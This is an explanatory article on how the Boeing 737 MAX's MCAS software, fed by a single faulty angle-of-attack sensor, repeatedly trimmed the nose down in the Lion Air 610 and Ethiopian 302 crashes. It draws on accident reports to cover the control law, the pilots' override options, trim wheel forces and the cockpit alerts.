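# How automation overruled pilots on a faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

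## Angle of attack, pitch trim and the two accidents in outline

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine, single-aisle airliner, the successor to the 737 Next Generation (737 NG). On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flying as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after takeoff from Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The first flight lasted about twelve minutes and the second about six, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had approved the aircraft. The FAA (2020) reviewed the design and traced both crashes to false data from a single sensor on the nose, which set off an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that repeatedly adjusted the tail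 to push the nose down. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and dozens of other regulators followed. The FAA did so on 13 March, once satellite tracking data and wreckage from the second crash pointed to a link with the first, and kept its order in force until 18 November 2020.

The two sensors went wrong in different ways. On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry, traced the misalignment to an earlier repair. The cause on the Ethiopian aircraft is disputed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensor's vane broke off when it struck an object, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's investigators searched the runway and found neither a bird nor a vane. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the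 B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) complained that the sensor's manufacturer had not examined possible electrical faults. MCAS acted on the high reading in both accidents, regardless of its cause.

### Angle of attack and the stall

The sensor measures angle of attack (AoA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a high angle of attack, because the air meets the wing from below.

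Lift increases with angle of attack up to a critical angle, around 15 to 18 degrees for many wing shapes. Beyond that angle, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and lift drops, which is called a stall. The angle determines when a wing stalls, although pilots often speak of a stalling speed. Flying slowly brings a wing closer to the stall because a slower wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight. A tight turn at high speed also does this because the wing has to carry more than the aircraft's weight.

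Pilots lower the nose to recover from an approaching stall because this reduces the angle of attack. An automatic nose-down command is therefore reasonable when the angle of attack really is high. If only the sensor reading is high, the same command pitches a normally flying aircraft toward the ground, which is especially dangerous shortly after takeoff, when the aircraft has little altitude. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, each with a small vane that turns to line up with the airflow.

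### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

A 737 pilot raises the nose by pulling the control column and lowers it by pushing. Cables carry the movement to the tail, where two hydraulic units move the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. If hydraulic pressure fails, the pilots can still move the elevators by muscle, as EAIB describes. These conventional controls differ from those of a fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 777, in which computers receive the pilot's input and command the surfaces. The 737 MAX also has flight control computers, which run the autopilot and some automatic trimming, but in manual flight the link from the column to the elevators does not pass through them. The elevators responded when the accident pilots pulled, but the trouble came from the tailplane in front of them.

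That surface is the horizontal stabilizer, the main part of the tailplane. On the 737, the whole stabilizer tilts. One electric motor turns a long screw that raises or lowers its leading edge through a total range of 17.1 degrees. When the leading edge is up, the air lifts the tail and the nose drops.

A pilot trims the aircraft by tilting the stabilizer. The pitch balance shifts when speed changes, fuel burns off or the flaps (the wing panels extended for takeoff and landing) retract, and the pilot then has to push or pull on the column to keep the nose in position. Doing that for hours would be exhausting, so the pilot presses a thumb switch on the control wheel, which moves the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its speed with no force on the column.

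Trimmed badly, it pulls steadily one way, and the elevator has to make up the difference. A textbook approximation shows how quickly this gets expensive. Suppose the stabilizer sits Δi degrees too far nose-down for the conditions. The extra elevator deflection Δδ that holds the nose level is roughly

Δδ = (k_s / k_e) × Δi

where k_s is the pitching effect of one degree of stabilizer and k_e that of one degree of elevator. The stabilizer carries the elevator with it when it tilts, while the elevator is only the rear strip, so k_s is larger than k_e. Each degree of mistrim then uses up more than one degree of elevator, and elevator travel is limited. Past some point, a column held fully back no longer stops the nose from dropping. The FAA concluded that this could follow from MCAS: several commands in a row left the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator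 alone.

A pilot can run out of strength before the elevators reach the end of their travel. Hydraulic units bear the air load on the elevators, so the pilot would feel almost nothing through the column if Boeing did not add resistance artificially. The elevator feel computer sets this resistance using the stabilizer's position and air pressure from two probes on the fin, so the column stiffens as the aircraft flies faster. The pressure due to airspeed rises with the square of the speed and nearly doubles between 250 and 350 knots, although the resistance need not follow that curve exactly. The larger the mistrim, the further back the pilot must hold the column, and holding it there takes more force at higher speed. An aircraft that is mistrimmed nose-down also tends to descend and gain speed, which makes the column heavier still.

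Near a stall, a module called elevator feel shift also roughly doubles the column force to discourage the pilot from pulling further. It too depends on measured angle of attack, so a false high reading can activate it when no stall is near. This seems to have happened on the Lion Air aircraft. After the flight before the accident, which was flown with the same faulty sensor, the captain reported a warning light that, according to KNKT, comes on when feel shift has been active for more than 30 seconds.

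KNKT found that the crews of both Lion Air flights reacted to the increasing force they felt on the control column, not to MCAS itself. They pulled back first and used the trim switches later, but not consistently enough to remove the force.

### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to correct how the control column felt at high angles of attack. Certification rules require the pull on the column to build up as a pilot brings an airliner towards a stall or tightens a turn, because a column that goes light at that moment makes it easy to pull too far. The 737 MAX has larger engines than the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings generate some lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which helps the nose up, so the pilot needs less pull to raise it further. In what the FAA called small areas of the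 flight envelope (the range of speeds, angles and loads for which an aircraft is designed), this made the column lighter than the rules allow.

Boeing found the problem through tests and analysis during preliminary design and considered several remedies. According to KNKT, it settled on some aerodynamic changes and new software, MCAS. The software went into the Speed Trim System, which earlier 737s had and which moves the stabilizer during manual flight to help the aircraft hold its speed. MCAS used the same stabilizer motor to trim the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the sensed angle of attack was high, so a pilot who wanted to keep the nose up had to pull harder. To the pilot, this felt like the heavier column that the rules require. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds.

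Boeing had a commercial reason for MCAS as well as a regulatory one. It wanted the MAX to handle like the 737 NG so that airlines could move pilots between the two without simulator training. KNKT lists this among the reasons for MCAS and notes that substantially different pitch behaviour would have made simulator training a requirement. The two motives are hard to separate, because the heavier column feel that satisfied the rules was also what 737 NG pilots were used to.

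Regulators and Boeing have differed over whether MCAS was a protection against stalling. Boeing insisted that it was not, and that its purpose was handling. The FAA held that the MAX would not comply with the rules without MCAS, but its post-accident work with Boeing also included tests to confirm that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour was acceptable with the function off. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international panel of regulators known as JATR, considered that MCAS and elevator feel shift could together count as stall identification or stall protection, depending on how the aircraft behaved without them. On balance, the evidence favours Boeing's description of the purpose. MCAS made up for a shortfall in column feel in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, such as steep high-speed turns and the approach to a stall. That purpose does little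 to defend the design, however, because a remedy for a rare shortfall in feel could move the aircraft's most powerful pitch control during an ordinary climb.

The stabilizer is meant to trim the aircraft, but MCAS used it to change the feel of the column, a use the rules were not written to cover. JATR believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have required a formal paper on this new use, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

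### Acting, warning, resisting and overruling

MCAS was one of several automatic functions on the 737 MAX that affected pitch, and they stood in quite different relations to the pilot.

The autopilot moves the elevators and trims the stabilizer, but only after a pilot has switched it on. A pilot can disconnect it by pressing a button on the control wheel or using the electric trim switches.

When the measured angle of attack gets too close to the stall, the stick shaker warns the pilots by rattling the control column with a motor that turns an off-centre weight. It is loud and unpleasant, but it moves no control surface, so a pilot who believes the warning is false can keep flying as before, though the shaking is very distracting.

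Elevator feel shift resists. It makes pulling harder without taking anything away, and a pilot who pulls hard enough still gets the elevator movement.

MCAS could overrule the pilot by moving the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling the nose up. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back opened a switch that stopped any nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still override MCAS by using the electric trim switches or by cutting power to the trim motor, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the trim switches.

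Whether MCAS resisted or overruled the pilot was partly a matter of degree. In a real approach to a stall, a single MCAS command resisted the pilot by making the column heavier, but the pilot could still pull through it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that even after a false activation, the pilot would be able to hold the flight path with the column alone and then trim the force away. If the pilot did not trim it all away, the next command started from a stabilizer already too far nose-down, and each further command left less elevator in reserve.

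## How MCAS turned one sensor reading into repeated nose-down commands

MCAS was software in the flight control computers and had no sensors of its own. It received its angle of attack reading from one of the plane's two vanes, and that reading passed through two computers before the stabilizer moved.

### From the vane to the trim motor

The vane turns a shaft inside the nose, and two devices called resolvers each convert the shaft's angle into an electrical signal. KNKT traced one signal to the stall warning computer on the vane's side of the aircraft, which drives the stick shaker, and the other to that side's air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which uses air pressure, temperature and angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude. The ADIRU also sends a corrected angle of attack to the flight control computer on the same side. When the conditions for MCAS are met, this computer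 commands the electric motor that tilts the stabilizer.

A bad vane angle affected more than MCAS. On the Lion Air accident flight, it set off the captain's stick shaker at liftoff. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's by about 10 to 15 knots and 200 to 500 feet. MCAS started only after the crew had retracted the flaps.

### One computer in charge, one sensor in use

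Both flight control computers contained the MCAS software, but only one ran it on a given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after the aircraft's power came on, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. The active computer used the angle of attack reading from its own side.

The Lion Air accident flight was the first of the day, so the left computer was in charge, and its data came from the misaligned left sensor. MCAS had also acted on that sensor's data the evening before, so the left computer must have been in charge then too. If the aircraft had stayed powered overnight, the right computer would have been in charge on the accident flight. The captain's stick shaker would still have gone off, but MCAS would have used data from a good sensor and would not have moved the stabilizer.

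According to Albright, a pilot who has written about the accident, each computer had access to the other's data, but the design did not allow it to use that data. Albright contrasts this with stall barrier systems, which push the nose down when the angle of attack shows that an aircraft has stalled. Most of these systems use two sensors, and if the two disagree, the system stops the push and sends the pilot a message.

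*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) also objects that MCAS would act on one sensor even after the aircraft had detected unreliable angle-of-attack data. KNKT's description of the displays supports this. The MAX's display system was meant to compare the two sensors and show a message if they differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, although the message did not work on most aircraft. MCAS itself did not compare the sensors. The accident flight's recorder shows that the two sensors were about 21 degrees apart during the takeoff roll, more than two minutes before the first automatic nose-down command that KNKT attributes to MCAS.

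MCAS probably inherited its reliance on a single sensor from the Speed Trim System, which already ran in one computer at a time. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered a second sensor, but its own hazard classification did not require one. Sensor failures were uncommon. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, but still one or two a year across the fleet, and KNKT concluded that Boeing should have foreseen and assessed such failures.

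### Wrong data in a valid signal

The stall warning computers and the ADIRUs monitor the resolver circuits in the angle of attack sensors. If they detect a fault, they discard the angle of attack and report the failure. These checks can catch a broken circuit, but not a wrong angle from a working circuit. The Lion Air aircraft flew with both kinds of faulty sensor within three days.

One resolver in the original left sensor had a break in its wiring that opened in the cold. At cruising altitude the signal dropped out, the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) marked the sensor's data invalid, and warning flags replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. The sensor worked normally on two short, low flights between Denpasar and Lombok. The airline should not have kept flying with this fault, but the fault could not activate MCAS because the computers did not use data marked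 invalid.

The recorder shows no failure flag for angle of attack from the left ADIRU on the two flights after the misaligned replacement sensor was installed. The sensor's data was *valid erroneous*, meaning that the signal passed the electrical checks but the value was wrong. A resolver measures the angle of its shaft, so its circuit can work correctly while the shaft sits at the wrong angle to the airflow. Losing the vane can have the same result, since the shaft and resolvers inside the nose may remain intact and keep producing readings unrelated to the airflow.

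Having two resolvers in each sensor did not help. KNKT found that one wrong switch setting on the repair shop's test instrument could have put the same error into both. The stick shaker and MCAS were both responding to the same misaligned sensor, although they might have looked like two independent indications of a stall because they used separate resolvers and separate computers.

A mechanic on the ground can find this kind of error by moving the vane to known positions and comparing the readings. When the NTSB and Boeing tried this on a sensor deliberately set 33 degrees off, the test detected the error. KNKT could not establish whether the mechanic in Denpasar did the test properly. In flight there is no known position to compare with, so the obvious alternative is to compare the vane with the one on the other side. A disagreement between them shows that something is wrong, but not which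 vane is at fault. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, argue for a third sensor, because a majority could then outvote the faulty one and MCAS could keep working.

Even without the other vane, the aircraft's speed could have shown that the reading was false. At a given angle of attack, lift rises with the square of speed. An aircraft at twice its stalling speed, with its wing really near the stalling angle, would produce about four times its weight in lift, which everyone on board would feel. The Lion Air aircraft was flying roughly level at up to about 300 knots. KNKT similarly notes that the instruments showed a fairly level nose and a fairly high speed while the stick shaker warned of a stall. The original MCAS used airspeed and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) to set its threshold and the size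 of its command, but not to test whether the angle of attack was believable.

### The control law

The descriptions by KNKT and the FAA allow a fairly complete reconstruction of the original law. In simplified form:

```
In the flight control computer in charge of this flight:

1. Check: autopilot off, flaps up, and own-side angle of attack
   above a threshold that depends on Mach number.

2. If all are true, set the size of the command from angle of
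   attack and Mach number (at most 2.5 degrees) and move the
   stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.

3. If a pilot uses the electric trim switches, stop.
   When the pilot releases them, reset and wait 5 seconds.
   Then go back to step 1.

4. If no pilot trims, make no further command. When the angle
   of attack falls below a reset threshold, move the stabilizer
   back nose-up to where it started, and reset.
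```

MCAS commanded less stabilizer movement at high speed, where a small movement has a large effect. At low Mach numbers, it could command up to 2.5 degrees, a limit Boeing had raised during development.

MCAS's control law is reasonable in a real manoeuvre. If a steep turn activates MCAS, the angle of attack falls as the pilot eases out of the turn, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to its starting position.

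A sensor with a constant error interferes with that last step. On the Lion Air aircraft,

α_read = α_true + 21°

where α_read is the angle that MCAS received and α_true is the actual one. MCAS would return the stabilizer only when α_read fell below the reset threshold T, which required

α_true < T − 21°

If T were 12 degrees (a figure chosen only for illustration), the true angle would have to fall below minus 9 degrees before MCAS would reverse its nose-down trim. At such an angle the wing would be pushing the aircraft down, so this would never happen in anything like normal flight.

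The reset in step 3 did the most damage because, with a false reading that never went away, it turned one unwanted command into a series. KNKT explains that the reset was based on the assumption that pilots would use the trim switches to bring the aircraft completely back into trim. That makes some sense, because if the pilot has retrimmed and the angle of attack is still too high five seconds later, the column is again too light and another increment of nose-down trim is needed.

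MCAS repeated its command only if the pilot used the trim switches. A crew that never touched them would have received only one command, of up to 2.5 degrees. According to the FAA, a press of any length reset MCAS, so a one-second press removed very little of the mistrim and still allowed another full command. KNKT lists three responses that would have kept the mistrim from building up: leaving the switches alone, trimming for long enough each time, or cutting power to the trim motor. Leaving the switches alone would have been strange, though, because pilots learn to trim when the column feels heavy.

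### Nine seconds down, twelve seconds back

At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command takes

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

The pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The Lion Air recorder gives the stabilizer's position in units on the cockpit trim scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. At one point, MCAS ran for 6 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.19 units to 4.67. The captain then trimmed nose-up for 7 seconds, and for 1 more second shortly afterwards, which brought it to 6.27.

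MCAS: (6.19 − 4.67) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.25 units per second

Captain: (6.27 − 4.67) ÷ 8 = 0.20 units per second

KNKT gives these times in whole seconds, so the rates are approximate, but the MCAS rate is close to the nominal 0.27 units per second. At 0.20 units per second, a pilot must hold the switch for about 12.5 seconds to undo a full command that MCAS applied in 9.3 seconds.

The 737's stabilizer trim motor runs at a fast rate when the flaps are out and a slow rate when they are in. MCAS worked only with the flaps in, but it used the fast rate, so it moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches, which used the slow rate.

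The trim switches had priority over MCAS and stopped it as soon as a pilot pressed them, so the pilot and MCAS alternated in trimming the aircraft. The captain released the switch at about 23:25:55 UTC, and MCAS started again at 23:26:00, after the five-second delay specified in its control law. The slower rate of the pilot's electric trim mattered because the pilot had to hold the switch longer each time, with the stick shaker active and the control column heavy.

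### How the mistrim built up

If MCAS runs for t_M seconds and the pilot then trims for t_P seconds, the stabilizer ends the cycle further nose-down by

Δs = 0.27 t_M − 0.20 t_P

The pilot breaks even when t_P is about 1.35 times t_M. Anything shorter leaves some mistrim behind, and the next command adds to it.

The captain nearly offset MCAS's nose-down trim for almost five and a half minutes. By KNKT's timings, MCAS ran for about 95 seconds of that period, over 21 activations, and the crew trimmed nose-up for about 120 seconds, roughly 1.3 times as long. The stabilizer stood at 6.19 units after the first exchange and at 5.4 at the end. No single exchange looks disastrous in the data, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

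The first officer then took over the controls, and the trim inputs became much shorter. These are the recorded values for the next 47 seconds:

| Trim command | Duration | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (starting position) | | 5.4 units |
| MCAS nose-down | 8 s | 3.4 |
| Pilot nose-up | 1 s | 3.5 |
| MCAS nose-down, then pilot nose-up | 3 s, then 1 s | 2.9 |
| Pilot nose-up | 4 s | 3.4 |
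| MCAS nose-down | 8 s | 1.3 |
| Pilot nose-up | 2 s | 1.3 |
| MCAS nose-down | 4 s | 0.3 |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the pilot trimmed it back up for 8. Fully countering MCAS would have taken the pilot about 31 seconds. The formula predicts a net nose-down movement of 4.6 units, and the flight recorder shows 5.1, which is reasonably close given that the times are rounded. By the end, the stabilizer was almost at its nose-down stop.

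MCAS limited each command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, but every reset made another 2.5 degrees available, so repeated commands could drive the stabilizer to the end of its travel. The FAA's review found that each command moved the stabilizer by a set increment regardless of its current position. An aircraft trimmed at 5 units could reach the end of travel in two full commands, and KNKT also considers two uncorrected cycles enough. With the five-second pause, two commands take about 24 seconds, plus however long the pilot presses the trim switch between them.

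A limit on MCAS's total stabilizer movement would not have been hard to define. The control law could have tracked how far MCAS had moved the stabilizer, or stopped at a position that left the pilot enough elevator authority to control the plane's pitch.

### Anti-stall system or handling aid

Many writers have called MCAS an anti-stall system, but Boeing insisted it was a handling aid. The two kinds of system need different protection against bad sensor data.

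Bergstra and Burgess set this out in terms of false positives (a high reading when the angle of attack is normal) and false negatives (a normal reading when the angle is high). If MCAS is there to prevent stalls, a false negative is critical because the protection fails when the aircraft needs it, so MCAS should act if either sensor reads high. If it is only a handling aid, an occasional false negative is tolerable and an unwanted activation is the greater danger, so it should act only if both sensors read high.

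Suppose each sensor independently has a small probability p of reading falsely high and q of reading falsely normal:

| Rule | Unwanted activation | Missed activation |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | p | q |
| Either sensor | about 2p | q² |
| Both sensors | p² | about 2q |

If p and q are both 1 in 100,000, requiring both sensors to trigger MCAS reduces unwanted activations to 1 in 10 billion but doubles missed ones. Letting either sensor trigger it has the opposite effect. The original MCAS used a single sensor, so it had neither advantage.

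Bergstra and Burgess speculate that Boeing's engineers may not have known whether the aircraft needed MCAS as stall protection. If so, alternating between single sensors might have seemed a naive compromise. They worked from public information, and there is no evidence that anyone at Boeing reasoned this way. The simpler explanation is that Boeing reused the Speed Trim System's arrangement for MCAS.

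Part of the disagreement is about which certification rule the aircraft would have broken without MCAS. KNKT names rules on control forces and manoeuvrability, which suggests that MCAS was a handling aid. Chris Brady, whose 737 website Bergstra and Burgess quote, names the rule on stall characteristics, which forbids abnormal nose-up pitching. That makes MCAS sound more like stall protection. Albright also leans this way, suggesting that without MCAS the nose could rise too far and the feel of the column could hinder recovery. But these accounts all describe much the same problem, a control column that feels light near the stall, which is both a handling defect and a stall risk.

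Bergstra and Burgess judge it very plausible that MCAS was not an anti-stall system, but they rely mainly on Boeing's repeated statements, so their judgement adds little independent support. The control law is better evidence, because it had gaps that would be serious in a system meant to prevent stalls. MCAS did nothing with the flaps extended, as they are when an airliner flies slowly near the ground. It stopped for at least five seconds whenever a pilot touched the trim switches. If the one sensor in use had read falsely low, MCAS would not have activated at all during the flight.

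A MAX needs MCAS or a comparable replacement to be certified, but it can safely finish a flight without it, as the regulators' work after the accidents also indicates. JATR recommended that the FAA review the aircraft's compliance with the rule on stall demonstration. After the tests of stall behaviour with MCAS off, the FAA approved a revised MCAS that shuts itself off when the two sensors disagree and requires no action from the crew when it does. The FAA is unlikely to have approved that design if a MAX without MCAS were unsafe to fly near the stall. Switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagreed would therefore have added little risk in the original design too.

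## How pilots could override MCAS and what the cockpit told them

A pilot could resist a false MCAS command in four ways: by pulling the control column, pressing the electric trim switches, cutting power to the trim motor, or moving the stabilizer by hand. Earlier 737s had all four, but Boeing changed how two of them worked on the MAX. None was enough by itself, so a crew had to combine them in a sensible order while most of the cockpit alerts indicated a different problem.

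### Pulling the column

Pulling the column raises the elevators, and on earlier 737s it also stopped any nose-down trim. Each column has a switching module that detects when a pilot moves it. A pull blocks nose-down trim and a push blocks nose-up trim, whether the trim command comes from a computer or a pilot's thumb switch. This column cutout is a good defence against unwanted trim because a pilot will pull back when the plane's nose drops unexpectedly, even without knowing the cause.

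According to KNKT, Boeing modified the first officer's switching module so that pulling back on the control column no longer cut out nose-down trim while MCAS was active. The cutout returned once MCAS had finished. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot command but not an MCAS command, and no light or message showed the pilots which of the two they faced.

That left the elevators, which took a lot of strength to hold. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilot pulled with more than 90 pounds of force after the first MCAS activation, according to BEA, the French accident investigation agency. US certification rules set a limit of 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one.

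### The electric trim switches

The thumb switches were the best immediate way to counter MCAS. Each control wheel has two side by side, one to power the motor and one to set its direction. A pilot has to press both the same way, so one stuck switch cannot start the motor. Pressing them stopped MCAS at once and moved the stabilizer back nose-up with almost no physical effort.

MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switches. A pilot could in principle have kept flying until landing by trimming fully after every MCAS command, but this would have taken up much of one pilot's attention for the rest of the flight.

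### Cutting power to the motor

Two cutout switches sit on the console behind the thrust levers, and moving either one to CUTOUT disconnects power from the trim motor. MCAS keeps running, but its commands no longer move the stabilizer. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the recorder captured a third MCAS command after the crew used the switches, but no stabilizer movement.

The switches stopped MCAS for as long as they stayed at CUTOUT, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabilizer where it was. The autopilot could not engage with the switches in that position. The order of actions therefore mattered. A crew could stop MCAS with the aircraft well trimmed by first using electric trim to remove the column force, then cutting the power before MCAS restarted. If they cut the power first, the column stayed heavy and they could relieve it only by turning the trim wheel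 by hand.

On earlier 737s, one of the two switches, labelled "auto", cut the computers' trim commands, and the other, labelled "main", cut the pilots'. Boeing wired the MAX's switches in series, so either one cut both kinds of command. Many commenters on the redesign wanted the older arrangement back because it would let a pilot stop MCAS and keep using the thumb switches. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the aircraft's return to service, rejected the change because the new MCAS disables itself when it detects certain failures.

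The commenters had a point about the original MCAS, but separate switches would have been of limited help. The checklists told pilots to move both switches to CUTOUT, so a crew that followed them exactly would have lost electric trim on an older 737 too. Separate switches would have helped a crew that understood the fault well enough to turn the "main" switch back on.

MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so pilots could have stopped it indirectly by extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot. The FAA warned that extending the flaps at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft hard to control. KNKT notes that the autopilot engages only if there is little or no force on the controls, so a pilot who is pulling hard cannot engage it.

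### Turning the trim wheel by hand

A large trim wheel on each side of the console connects to the stabilizer by cables. The wheels spin whenever the stabilizer moves, and a pilot can stop the movement by gripping a wheel. With the motor off, a pilot can fold out a handle and crank the stabilizer by hand. This is slow because moving the stabilizer one degree takes about 15 turns.

Turning the trim wheel by hand can also be very hard work. The stabilizer's pivot is towards its rear, and the screw that moves it is attached at the front. When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, its leading edge is too high, and the air tends to push it higher still. A pilot who pulls the column to stop the nose from dropping also raises the elevators at the back of the tailplane. The air pushes the elevators down, which twists the stabilizer's leading edge up as well. To trim the nose up, the pilot has to use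 the wheel to bring the leading edge down against both loads.

Pulling back on the column therefore makes the trim wheel harder to turn. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, likewise says that holding the column back against a nose-down stabilizer puts an immense load on the tail. Easing the pull would help, but the nose would drop. Higher speed worsens the problem by increasing both loads.

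The Ethiopian investigators tested how hard the trim wheel could be to turn. Their first trials, described in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020), took place in a simulator. One pilot held the aircraft level with the column while the other tried to turn the wheel twice. If one pilot could not move it, both tried together.

| Stabilizer position | 220 knots | 250 knots | 300 knots |
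|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 units | 2.3 units of mistrim; two turns with some difficulty | not rated | not rated |
| 3.5 units | 3.3 units; great difficulty, under two turns | not rated | not rated |
| 2.5 units | 4.3 units; barely moved, under one turn | 3.7 units; would not move | 2.8 units; would not move |

The last row matters most because the stabilizer was close to 2.5 units when the Ethiopian crew tried the wheel. Along that row, the mistrim gets smaller as speed rises, since a faster aircraft needs less nose-up trim, but the wheel still gets harder to turn. At 300 knots it would not move with 2.8 units of mistrim, while at 220 knots it still moved with 3.3. Slowing down should therefore have helped, even though it would have increased the mistrim. However, these results are pilots' impressions from a simulator, not measurements.

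The investigators then measured the force on the handle at Boeing's flight control test rig in Seattle. With the aircraft in trim, turning the wheel took about 9 pounds of force on the ground, 15 pounds at 250 knots and 21 pounds at 340 knots, the maximum operating speed. At 21 pounds the movement was already jerky, the effort affected the participants' speech, and they judged that 15 turns would be tiring. The wheel also felt heavier than in a training simulator, which suggests that simulator practice could lead pilots to expect a lighter wheel.

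With 1.5 units of mistrim at 340 knots, the force was between 30 and 40 pounds. Nobody could turn the wheel with one hand, although it was possible with two. The rig could not simulate a larger mistrim, but the Ethiopian aircraft had about 2.5 units at that speed. A rough estimate for the accident flight is possible if the force rises steadily with mistrim, starting from the 21 pounds measured in trim and the 35 pounds that the investigators expected at 1.5 units:

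(35 − 21) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 9.3 pounds per unit

21 + (2.5 × 9.3) ≈ 44 pounds

Getting back into trim would have taken about 38 turns (2.5 × 15), the first of them at close to that force. This helps explain why the first officer said, within seconds of trying, that the wheel was not working.

Pilots can make the trim wheel easier to turn with a method sometimes called the roller coaster technique. The pilot flying eases the pull on the column and lets the nose drop, which reduces the load on the tail, while the other pilot quickly cranks the wheel. They then level off and repeat this until the aircraft is back in trim. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* describes a simulator demonstration in which a crew recovered a badly mistrimmed 737 this way, after finding the wheel impossible to turn without it. But each cycle loses altitude, and a crew that has just taken off has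 little to spare. The pilot must also deliberately let the nose drop in an emergency where it is already dropping.

Several organisations objected to relying on the wheel. Aviation Week's *Input On Proposed MAX Changes Spotlight Broader 737 Fleet Issues* reports a complaint by the United Arab Emirates' regulator that the forces needed to turn the wheel had been certified by analysis rather than flight testing, or tested on aircraft other than the MAX. The British pilots' union, quoted by AirInsight, argued that no flight control should need both pilots to operate it, because in an emergency one should fly while the other works through the checklist.

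During the redesign, the FAA measured the strength of men and women of various sizes, checked the wheel forces in flight up to the maximum operating speed, and found the forces acceptable. The tests included mistrims well beyond anything the new MCAS could cause. Without a figure for those mistrims, it is hard to tell whether the finding conflicts with the Ethiopian trials. The FAA attributed the forces in the accident to a large mistrim combined with excessive speed, which is consistent with both sets of tests.

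### What a false angle of attack did to the displays

The pilots had to deal with more than the trim problem. The stick shaker started first. Only the shaker on the faulty sensor's side activated, but both pilots could feel it because the control columns were mechanically linked. They had no convenient way to turn it off, because its circuit breakers were too awkwardly placed for the FAA to accept pulling them as an emergency procedure.

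The false angle also corrupted the airspeed and altitude on that side. An aircraft measures altitude from static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air, and airspeed from the difference between total pressure, measured by a forward-facing probe, and static pressure:

pressure due to airspeed = total pressure − static pressure

Airflow around the fuselage disturbs the static pressure reading by an amount that depends on the angle of attack, so the computer uses that angle to correct the reading. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the false angle made the corrected static pressure too high. Higher static pressure indicates a lower altitude. It also reduces the difference between total and static pressure, which the computer uses to calculate airspeed, so the captain's altitude and airspeed both read too low. Boeing recalculated the uncorrected pressures for the investigators and found them identical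 on the two sides. The pressure probes were working properly, and the two sides' readings disagreed only because of the correction.

Other parts of the captain's display were wrong too. The stall warning computer calculated a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and no computer rejected this as impossible. Red and black stripes, which normally mark the speeds at which the stick shaker operates, should have filled the edge of the captain's speed scale for most of the flight. Later, the overspeed warning sounded while the stall warning was still active.

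The false reading also affected the engines. Shortly after takeoff, a computer normally commands the autothrottle to reduce thrust for the climb. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, this computer used the falsely low altitude and did not detect that the aircraft had climbed high enough. When the left and right airspeeds then drifted more than 25 knots apart, it stopped sending valid thrust targets. The thrust levers stayed at the takeoff setting, which helped the aircraft reach the speed that made the trim wheel hard to turn.

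### Why the alerts pointed to an airspeed problem

The main alerts that could follow from a false high angle were these:

| Alert | Condition | What it suggests to a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Sensed angle of attack too high | A stall is close |
| IAS DISAGREE | Airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for over 5 seconds | An airspeed display is wrong |
| ALT DISAGREE | Altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for over 5 seconds | An altitude display is wrong |
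| FEEL DIFF PRESS | Hydraulic pressures in the elevator feel system differ by 25 percent for over 30 seconds | The elevator feel system has a fault |

None of these alerts refers to the stabilizer. The FEEL DIFF PRESS light comes closest to indicating a heavy control column, but it refers to the hydraulics of the feel system. It comes on because elevator feel shift raises the pressure in that system. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left vane's heater failed at the same moment as its angle reading. The resulting anti-ice caution identified the vane but indicated a loss of heating, which is not an obvious clue to a trim problem.

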